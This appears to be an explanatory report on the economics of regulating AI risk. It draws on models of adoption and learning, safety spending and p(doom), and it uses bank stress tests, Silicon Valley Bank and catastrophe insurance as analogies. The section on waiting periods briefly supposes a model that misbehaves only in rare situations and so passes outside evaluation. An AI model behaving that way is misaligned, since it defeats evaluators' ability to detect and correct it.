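### When people can learn only by using AI

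In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans instead assumes that learning depends on use. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI.

Suppose each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, causes damage of 4. The planner gives the second period 90 percent as much weight as the first. If the planner has no chance to learn, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent.

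Now suppose that probability is 35 percent, but the planner can learn from use and withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period (1 − 0.35 × 4), but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is not, which has a 65 percent chance, the second period is worth 0.9, so the average gain from learning is 0.585. Over both periods, the planner gains 0.185 on average.

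In general, full adoption pays when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where b is the benefit, d is the damage and δ is now the weight on the second period. With these numbers the limit is 39 percent. (Gans's 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own derivation leads to a plus.)

If the planner can't withdraw AI, the best amount of early adoption changes.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best early adoption with no learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
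|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 27% | None | All | 45% |
| 35% | None | All | None |

If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner limits it so that less of the economy is committed to AI if it proves harmful. A mildly pessimistic planner adopts more than it otherwise would, because some use of AI is the only way to learn whether it is harmful. If laboratories had an even chance of finding the harm without anyone using AI, the planner would wait in all three irreversible cases.

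How people discover harms matters as much as how likely those harms are. Gans thinks laboratories can find a product's direct effects but may miss those that depend on how people react. A new social media algorithm, for example, may seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it.

The model probably exaggerates how widely a technology must be adopted before people discover its harms, because in it a trial covering 1 percent of the economy has only a 1 percent chance of finding a harm. If a product injures one user in 1,000 each year, a one-year trial with 100,000 people would produce about 100 injuries, enough to reveal the harm without releasing the product to everyone. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing. Such trials work much less well for harms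 that are very rare or take decades to appear.

Learning from use also requires a later period in which to apply the lessons. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, all of which a society can survive and respond to. The argument therefore gives no reason to try out something that might kill everyone.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) assumes that people learn both by waiting and by using the technology, and that nobody can scale it back down. It compares taxes, fixed caps and other rules for a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee limits how far the firm may expand by each date, and the regulator revises the limit as evidence arrives. The firm may still expand more slowly than the limit allows. When it does, it has usually seen bad news or wants to keep its options open,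 and in the model its caution also benefits everyone else.

### When developers are more optimistic than everyone else

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether taxes can correct the decisions of a developer who is more optimistic than the public about its product's safety. Economists often recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others.

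Suppose a product would earn $10 million but might do $100 million of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 20 percent, and the developer puts it at 2 percent. If the developer has to pay for any damage afterwards, it expects to pay $2 million on average, so it releases the product. The regulator expects average damage of $20 million, twice what the product would earn. Making mortgage lenders keep part of the risk likewise does little to discourage risky loans when the lenders don't expect losses.

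Charging $20 million in advance would prevent this release, but the developer also has to decide how many people to test a product on. An optimistic developer expects the test to lead to a profitable launch, so it overvalues testing and exposes too many people. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer who sees twice the benefit relative to the cost will want a test four times as large. A tax that corrected this would have to depend on the developer's optimism, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

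Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can do better by capping the size of the test and then approving or withdrawing the product based on the results. Under this policy, optimistic and cautious developers run the same test. The finding assumes that the regulator's beliefs are the right ones and that the product can be withdrawn after the test.

### What it is worth paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on making AI safer, rather than how fast to adopt it. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arise once in the next two decades, removing it could be worth around 5 percent of GDP a year over that period.

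How much to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and no amount of spending could remove more than half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how this result changes when each assumption is changed on its own.

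| Assumption | Main example | Alternative | Best yearly spending under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of preventing a death | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| People in future generations who count | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

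Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, all ignoring future generations. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in 65.1 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. For the United States, 1 percent is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school.

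The 65.1 percent depends on ranges that Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is worthwhile. For example, the simulations give equal weight to every extinction risk from 0 to 2 percent, and to every value from 0 to 99 percent for the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. Very little evidence supports either range.

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest of these assumptions. If spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, with everything else as in the main example, the best amount to spend would be zero. But Jones's calculation does show that a 1 percent risk is large enough to act on, even for people who care only about those alive today, which rules out one common reason for inaction.

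### Extinction and the value of extreme wealth

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. They compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where it either raises growth to 30 percent or kills everyone at the start. They use a discount rate of 3 percent.

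How much caution economic models support for transformative AI depends almost entirely on how much people value becoming extremely rich. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 45 percent. Growiec and Prettner consider it more realistic that well-being has a ceiling. In their main version of that case, people should accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000.

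That gap comes partly from a less visible assumption about how far consumption today exceeds subsistence. In the version where well-being has a ceiling, it equals 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. Growiec and Prettner's results match a starting C of about 47,000. Someone at that level already has 99.998 percent of the greatest possible well-being, so even unlimited wealth would add almost nothing. If C were 50 today, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 1 percent, roughly a thousand times higher.

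Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that builds up as AI makes people richer, with nobody acting to reduce it. In every case they tried with a ceiling on well-being, this hazard meant that people should not choose transformative AI. Faster growth brings more wealth but also raises the hazard sooner.

Even without a ceiling, they find that people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. That sacrifice would be smaller than it sounds, because consumption would grow by 30 percent a year, returning to today's level after about seven years. The figure also assumes that the sacrifice removes the entire risk, whereas Jones allows for spending that achieves little.

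### Resilience as an alternative to delay

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, instead of restricting AI on the assumption that it will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. Because nobody can predict every harm, they favour measures that would help in many possible futures.

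Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives an idea of how much resilience could help. A school that kept teachers able to work without AI, for instance, could switch back more easily. If such preparation cut the chance of a sector being trapped from 50 to 10 percent, adoption would be worthwhile if the believed probability of danger was below about 23 percent, up from 4.5 percent. Halving the damage instead would raise the threshold to 12 percent.

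Gans suggests several investments of this kind, including better cybersecurity, trusted sources of information and support for people who lose their jobs. Funding several AI designs would also help, since regulators could then move people to another design if the dominant one proved harmful. In Gans's model, these investments partly replace learning by use, because people who can limit a harm gain less from discovering it early.

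Building resilience takes time, however. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that slower expansion gives governments time to write new rules and researchers time to develop safeguards, so resilience can be a reason for delay as well as an alternative to it. Resilience also helps little against extinction, because recovery would be impossible.

### Which assumptions fit AI

No single assumption about reversibility fits every use of AI. A company can withdraw a customer service chatbot in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger before releasing a downloadable model than before deploying a chatbot.

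Some harms are also discovered through testing, and others only after release. The AI Security Institute found that new models could break into simulated company networks that no security team was watching, so people learned about that ability without waiting for criminals to demonstrate it. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy after customers had started using it. Testing can also harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's own tests.

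Gans and the more cautious economists therefore disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Gans makes a good case for trying AI sooner when the potential harm is limited, shows up quickly, and is something a company can undo. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution fits better when the harm might be permanent or could grow faster than people learn about it. A regulator could follow both by letting companies deploy chatbots quickly while moving slowly on agents that control power stations.

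All these calculations also need a starting estimate of the danger, and AI's record is too short to provide one. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20 percent by doubling a figure from a survey of AI experts. In the 3 percent growth example, a starting estimate of 20 percent means waiting 14 years to adopt, 10 percent means waiting about six, and 4 percent means adopting immediately.

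## How to set rules when the data contain no disaster

Economic models can calculate how much caution an estimated danger warrants, but someone has to supply the estimate. Banks, insurers and governments have several ways to limit risks that do not appear in their records. These methods differ in whether they help against harms nobody has imagined, who chooses the bad scenario, and whether people still apply them after a long period without a disaster.

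### Why quiet years lower a bank's measured risk

After the stock market crash of October 1987, banks began to measure trading risk with *value-at-risk*, a loss they should exceed only rarely. They usually estimate it from recent data. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $23 million at the 99 percent level, the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Banks use the figure to limit what traders can hold, and regulators use it to set capital requirements.

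Suppose the daily change in the value of a bank's trades has a standard deviation of $10 million. If the changes follow a bell curve, the 99 percent value-at-risk is 2.33 times that, or $23 million. After some quiet years the standard deviation falls to $4 million and the value-at-risk to $9 million. If the bank's limit is fixed at $23 million, it can now hold two and a half times as much. When markets become turbulent again, the larger holdings have a value-at-risk of $58 million.

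Value-at-risk also does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold. A guarantee with a 4 percent yearly chance of costing $60 million adds nothing to a fund's yearly value-at-risk at the 95 percent level.

In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared the decade before the 2008 crisis with much longer British records. GDP growth had varied about four times as much over the long run as in that decade, and inflation seven times as much. Regulators made banks prepare for the worst year in 25, but the 25 years to 2007 had been mild too. GDP growth in the worst of those years was −1.4 percent, while the worst year in 25 averaged −3.8 percent over the whole record.

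Share prices were even more misleading. Their monthly changes had a standard deviation of 4.1 percent both in the decade to June 2007 and over three centuries, so a risk manager who checked only that figure would have seen nothing unusual. But the recent decade had no extreme months, so an insurer that relied on it would have charged about a tenth of the fair price for protection against share prices falling by more than half.

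In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane calculated that if daily losses followed a bell curve, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen only about once in the age of the universe, so it is much more likely that the model was wrong.

### Adding a bad year, and raising capital in booms

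In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, told them to add a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a 12-month period of severe stress. In the example above, the stressed figure for the original trades stays at $23 million however long markets stay quiet. The two figures add up to $47 million in turbulent times and $33 million in quiet ones, so measured risk falls by 30 percent instead of 60. But this method needs a bad year in the data, and in 2006 CDOs made of subprime bonds had none on record.

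*Countercyclical capital buffers* rely on a warning sign that appears before a crash. Under standards agreed in 2010, regulators can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. As a guide, they compare the ratio of lending to GDP with its long-run trend. The buffer starts when the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend and reaches its usual maximum, 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, at 10 points above. Baron and Xiong's results support this approach because fast lending growth predicted crashes in bank shares even when shareholders seemed unworried.

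Bank capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the Bank of England cut the capital buffer it required of banks from 1 percent to zero so that they could keep lending, although regulators had not designed the buffer for a pandemic.

One weakness of the buffer is that regulators don't have to follow the guide. The Federal Reserve had never set its buffer above zero when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. A very long boom also raises the trend that lending is compared with, which makes the lending look more normal.

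### Who writes the stress test

Stress tests can be run without data from a past disaster, but somebody has to choose a bad scenario. A few years before the 2008 crisis, British officials asked banks what scenarios they used and found that they were very mild. According to Haldane, one banker explained that nobody had any reason to show managers a severe result, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

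That account supports the incentive explanation for weak tests, though it comes from only one banker. Officials later asked banks to model a crisis like the one then under way, and some replied that a new test would take months. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to satisfy regulators, not to manage risk.

Haldane wanted officials to write common scenarios, partly because they ought to be less prone to disaster myopia than bankers. But he also admitted that the tests officials required before the crisis relied too heavily on the quiet decade.

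Official stress tests began well. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest US banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Feldberg (2024), who was a Federal Reserve analyst in 2009, told a congressional committee that the test was "a revelation and a revolution" in bank supervision. However, supervisors designed it in the middle of a crisis, when it was already obvious that banks could fail. Feldberg recommends using several scenarios and making tests countercyclical, or harsher in good times.

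### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing rise in interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its new deposits into long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. The size of the fall depends on a bond's *duration*, roughly the average time investors wait for their money. If the duration is six years, each percentage-point rise in rates cuts the price by about 6 percent.

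The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 put the ten-year government bond yield at 0.7 percent, according to Mises Wire, a free-market institute's publication. The actual yield started the year at about 1.5 percent and passed 4 percent in October. On $100 billion of six-year bonds, the scenario implies a gain of about $5 billion, while the actual rise implies a loss of about $15 billion. The Federal Reserve's baseline forecast, with a yield of 2.5 percent, was worse for a bank with large bond holdings than its severe scenario.

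CU Times (2023) reports that, except in 2013 and 2015, nearly all the official stress-test scenarios combined a recession with falling short-term rates. Each scenario included six US interest rates among its 28 variables, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, so testing rising rates would not have required a new method. The scenario writers seem to have been preparing for another crisis like 2008. Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* points out that the Federal Reserve published the results of another test with falling rates in June 2023, three months after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

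Silicon Valley Bank never took the Federal Reserve's stress test, so a better scenario probably would not have saved it. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank crossed the $100 billion size threshold in June 2021 but would not have faced its first official test until 2024. Such delays were normal. Fortune (2023) reported that Charles Schwab crossed the threshold in 2019 and took its first test in 2022.

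The bank's managers also had warnings from their own calculations. The bank had exceeded its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers responded by changing their assumptions about how long deposits would stay. Around the same time, they removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its internal tests for surviving heavy withdrawals, and managers switched to milder assumptions. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and the share price, not on any measure of risk.

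On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. The bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, and California's regulator closed it that day. According to American Banker, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later cited the failure as proof that the Fed's approach to stress testing was insufficient and called for several exploratory scenarios.

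In 2009, Haldane suggested another remedy, the *reverse stress test*, in which a bank starts with its own failure and works out what could cause it. A bank with $15 billion of capital and $100 billion of six-year bonds would find that a 2.5-point rise in rates wipes out its capital. It doesn't first have to imagine the inflation or war that might push rates up. Its managers could still dismiss such a rise as impossible, or change the assumptions.

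### Simulated hurricanes

Insurers can test themselves against far more scenarios than a bank regulator writes. A *catastrophe model*, like the one Karen Clark's firm was running before Hurricane Andrew, replaces an insurer's history of losses with thousands of years of simulated events. For hurricanes it works in four steps:

1. The computer generates storms, drawing each one's path, size and strength from ranges that fit the weather records.
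2. It calculates the wind speed at every insured building.
3. It estimates the damage to each building from its construction, using engineering studies and past claims.
4. It applies deductibles and policy limits to find what the insurer would pay.

After 10,000 simulated years, the insurer can rank the yearly losses. The 100th largest is an estimate of the 1-in-100-year loss. The calculation uses the buildings on the coast today, so it avoids the mistake Florida's insurers made before Andrew.

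Few insurers relied on catastrophe models before Hurricane Andrew. Afterwards the models became standard for insurers and their reinsurers, and in 1995 Florida created a commission to review the ones insurers use to justify their rates. This left companies that might prefer a mild scenario less free to choose one.

Twenty calm years do not make storms rarer in a catastrophe model's simulations, so these models should remain reliable in quiet periods. But their storm frequencies come from a limited weather record, and they include only the processes someone has programmed. A model of wind damage, for example, will miss the flood from a broken levee. Catastrophe modellers also understand wind far better than anyone understands how an AI system might cause a disaster.

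### Imagined AI disasters with estimated costs

*Dark Speculation* adapts this approach to a danger that has no physical model. Carpenter and colleagues start from a US terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the direction of the wind.

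One proposal for AI is that an agency write detailed stories of catastrophes. A separate group of experienced underwriters would estimate how often each event might happen and what it would cost. The agency would publish the story and the updated risk estimate, then write another. A good story would also identify the decisions that could have prevented the disaster.

Adding these estimates to the recorded losses would make the total less misleading, since one rare catastrophe could outweigh everything in the record. But the procedure can also reduce exaggerated fears. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through New York subway cars. A reader may react mainly to the horror of the outcome, but an underwriter has to consider every step. If there are five steps, and each has an even chance of success once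 the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan has about a 3 percent chance of working. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters helps, because people who invent a story may come to find it too plausible.

But a low estimate for one story should not reassure anyone about the whole category. If 30 unrelated plans each have a 3 percent chance of succeeding, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one does. The underwriters would also get little feedback on their estimates, since most of these events would not happen in their lifetimes whether the true chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

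Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that nobody forgets an event once someone has observed or imagined it. In disaster myopia, people do forget. An agency could keep descriptions of such events on file through decades without a catastrophe, but officials might stop reading them or cut the agency's budget.

### When insurers can act as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this incentive makes companies safer, given that insured companies also have less to lose from carelessness. Insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them, fund safety research, and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. But they can also underprice risk to win customers, or encourage companies to hide information and meet requirements without becoming safer.

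Suppose an AI developer with $20 billion of assets has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and could halve that chance by spending $300 million a year. The precaution would prevent an average of $500 million in damage a year, so it is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so it would save just $100 million a year and would not take the precaution. If the law made the developer insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer could see the precaution, the premium would fall by about $500 million a year and the developer would pay for the precaution. If the insurer could not see the precaution, the premium would stay the same and the developer would have no financial reason to act.

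Trout therefore favours a narrow rule that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer would not be allowed to insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout's employer would benefit from more AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

Finding the money would be difficult because today's AI insurance policies are far too small. Competing insurers may also cut prices during years without claims, as lenders did in the 1970s. A single joint insurer would avoid that competition, but the companies paying the premiums would own it and want premiums low.

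### Trials that grow in stages

Insurance and stress tests start from harms someone can describe. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company offers a new product to a limited number of customers under supervision. Such a trial can reveal harms nobody predicted. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI.

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 users and expands tenfold whenever a stage passes without a serious injury. By the rule of three, if n users have had no serious injury, the chance of one per user is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The next stage adds about 10n users, so it should cause at most about 30 serious injuries on average. The same limit applies at every stage and to any kind of injury, as long as somebody notices it before the next expansion.

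A small trial would not have revealed a slow harm like mesothelioma, or the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer, which depended on total worldwide use. The limit is also based on the number of injuries, regardless of their severity, so it is not reassuring if a single failure could kill millions. And a trial can harm outsiders, as OpenAI's test did.

### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate AI before deciding what to restrict. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Because competent institutions take years to build, a government that waits for clear evidence may not have time to build them.

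Winter and Bullock recommend rules that make AI developers report on their models, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, information-sharing between allied governments, government testing of models before release, and better protection against model theft. These measures would help with many dangers, including some nobody has imagined. They expect the measures to place a negligible burden on companies. That seems right for whistleblower protection but optimistic for mandatory testing, which could delay a release.

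Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows that a regulator can have this capacity and still act too late. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. In February 2023, its staff cited the bank as an example of serious risk in a briefing to the Board. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to fix the problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The review blames a culture in which supervisors sought consensus and kept gathering more evidence.

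Supervisory capacity can also shrink in good times. Scheduled hours for supervising the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while it grew rapidly.

Governments and companies can act sooner if they decide in advance what would make them act. Carpenter and colleagues discuss Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which an AI developer would shut down a model that showed a specified dangerous ability. Such a commitment cannot cover an ability that nobody thought to list.

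### Waiting before one model helps build the next

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a delay that would not depend on finding a dangerous ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI developers need to slow down but rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal that would require a developer with a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to stop AI models from building ever stronger successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay,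 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay.

The main criticism is that the waits are too short, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model would do work that takes 50 days with the new one, so they would lose only ten days. A dozen such waits would set them back four months.

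More detailed modelling gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates use the project's model, so they are not independent. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay slowed progress by only two or three days because other research continued, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

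| Measure | Estimated delay to the most advanced AI |
|---|---|
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days (Gould and Bostock), about 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| One six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |

Besides causing delay, a 60-day wait would give outside evaluators more time to examine a model before it influenced its successor. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI. With ten times as long, evaluators might find a problem nobody had predicted. But a model that misbehaves only in rare situations could still pass, and a developer could avoid the wait by making many improvements too small to count as significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

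Other critics disagree about the direction of policy. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work by companies can make the risk acceptable. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Audits and tests could cost small companies proportionally more than Anthropic. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models.

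### Keeping a rule through the quiet years

| Method | Does it help with a harm nobody has imagined? | Who chooses the scenario? | Does it survive a long quiet period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | No | Nobody, since it comes from recent data | No, unless it includes a stressed period |
| Capital buffers | Yes, if the harm is a financial loss the capital can cover | No scenario needed | Only if regulators follow the guide |
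| Official stress tests | Only by luck, though reverse tests do better | Regulators | Poorly, since scenarios tend to repeat the last crisis |
| Catastrophe models | No | Modellers, with outside review in Florida | Well |
| Dark Speculation | It helps people imagine more harms | An agency separate from the underwriters | Only if officials keep funding and using it |
| Mandatory AI insurance | Partly, if policies cover any cause | The insurer | Doubtful, since premiums may fall |
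| Staged trials | Yes, if it appears quickly and on a small scale | No scenario needed | Yes, if every new product needs a trial |
| Government capacity | Partly | Officials, as evidence arrives | Doubtful, since budgets and attention may fall |
| Waiting periods | Yes, if it appears during the wait | No scenario needed | Yes, while the rule stays in force |

Legislators can weaken any of these rules when the danger seems remote. In 2018, ten years after the financial crisis, Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. The Federal Reserve then eased its own requirements. Under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced an official stress test sooner. Its holdings of easily sold assets would also have been about 9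 percent below the required level in December 2022, which would have forced it to act three months before the run.

Rules are better protected against forgetting if they stay in force until somebody makes the case for repeal than if officials must renew them every year. But the same protection can preserve a mistaken rule, such as the cancer warning that the United States kept on saccharin until 2000.
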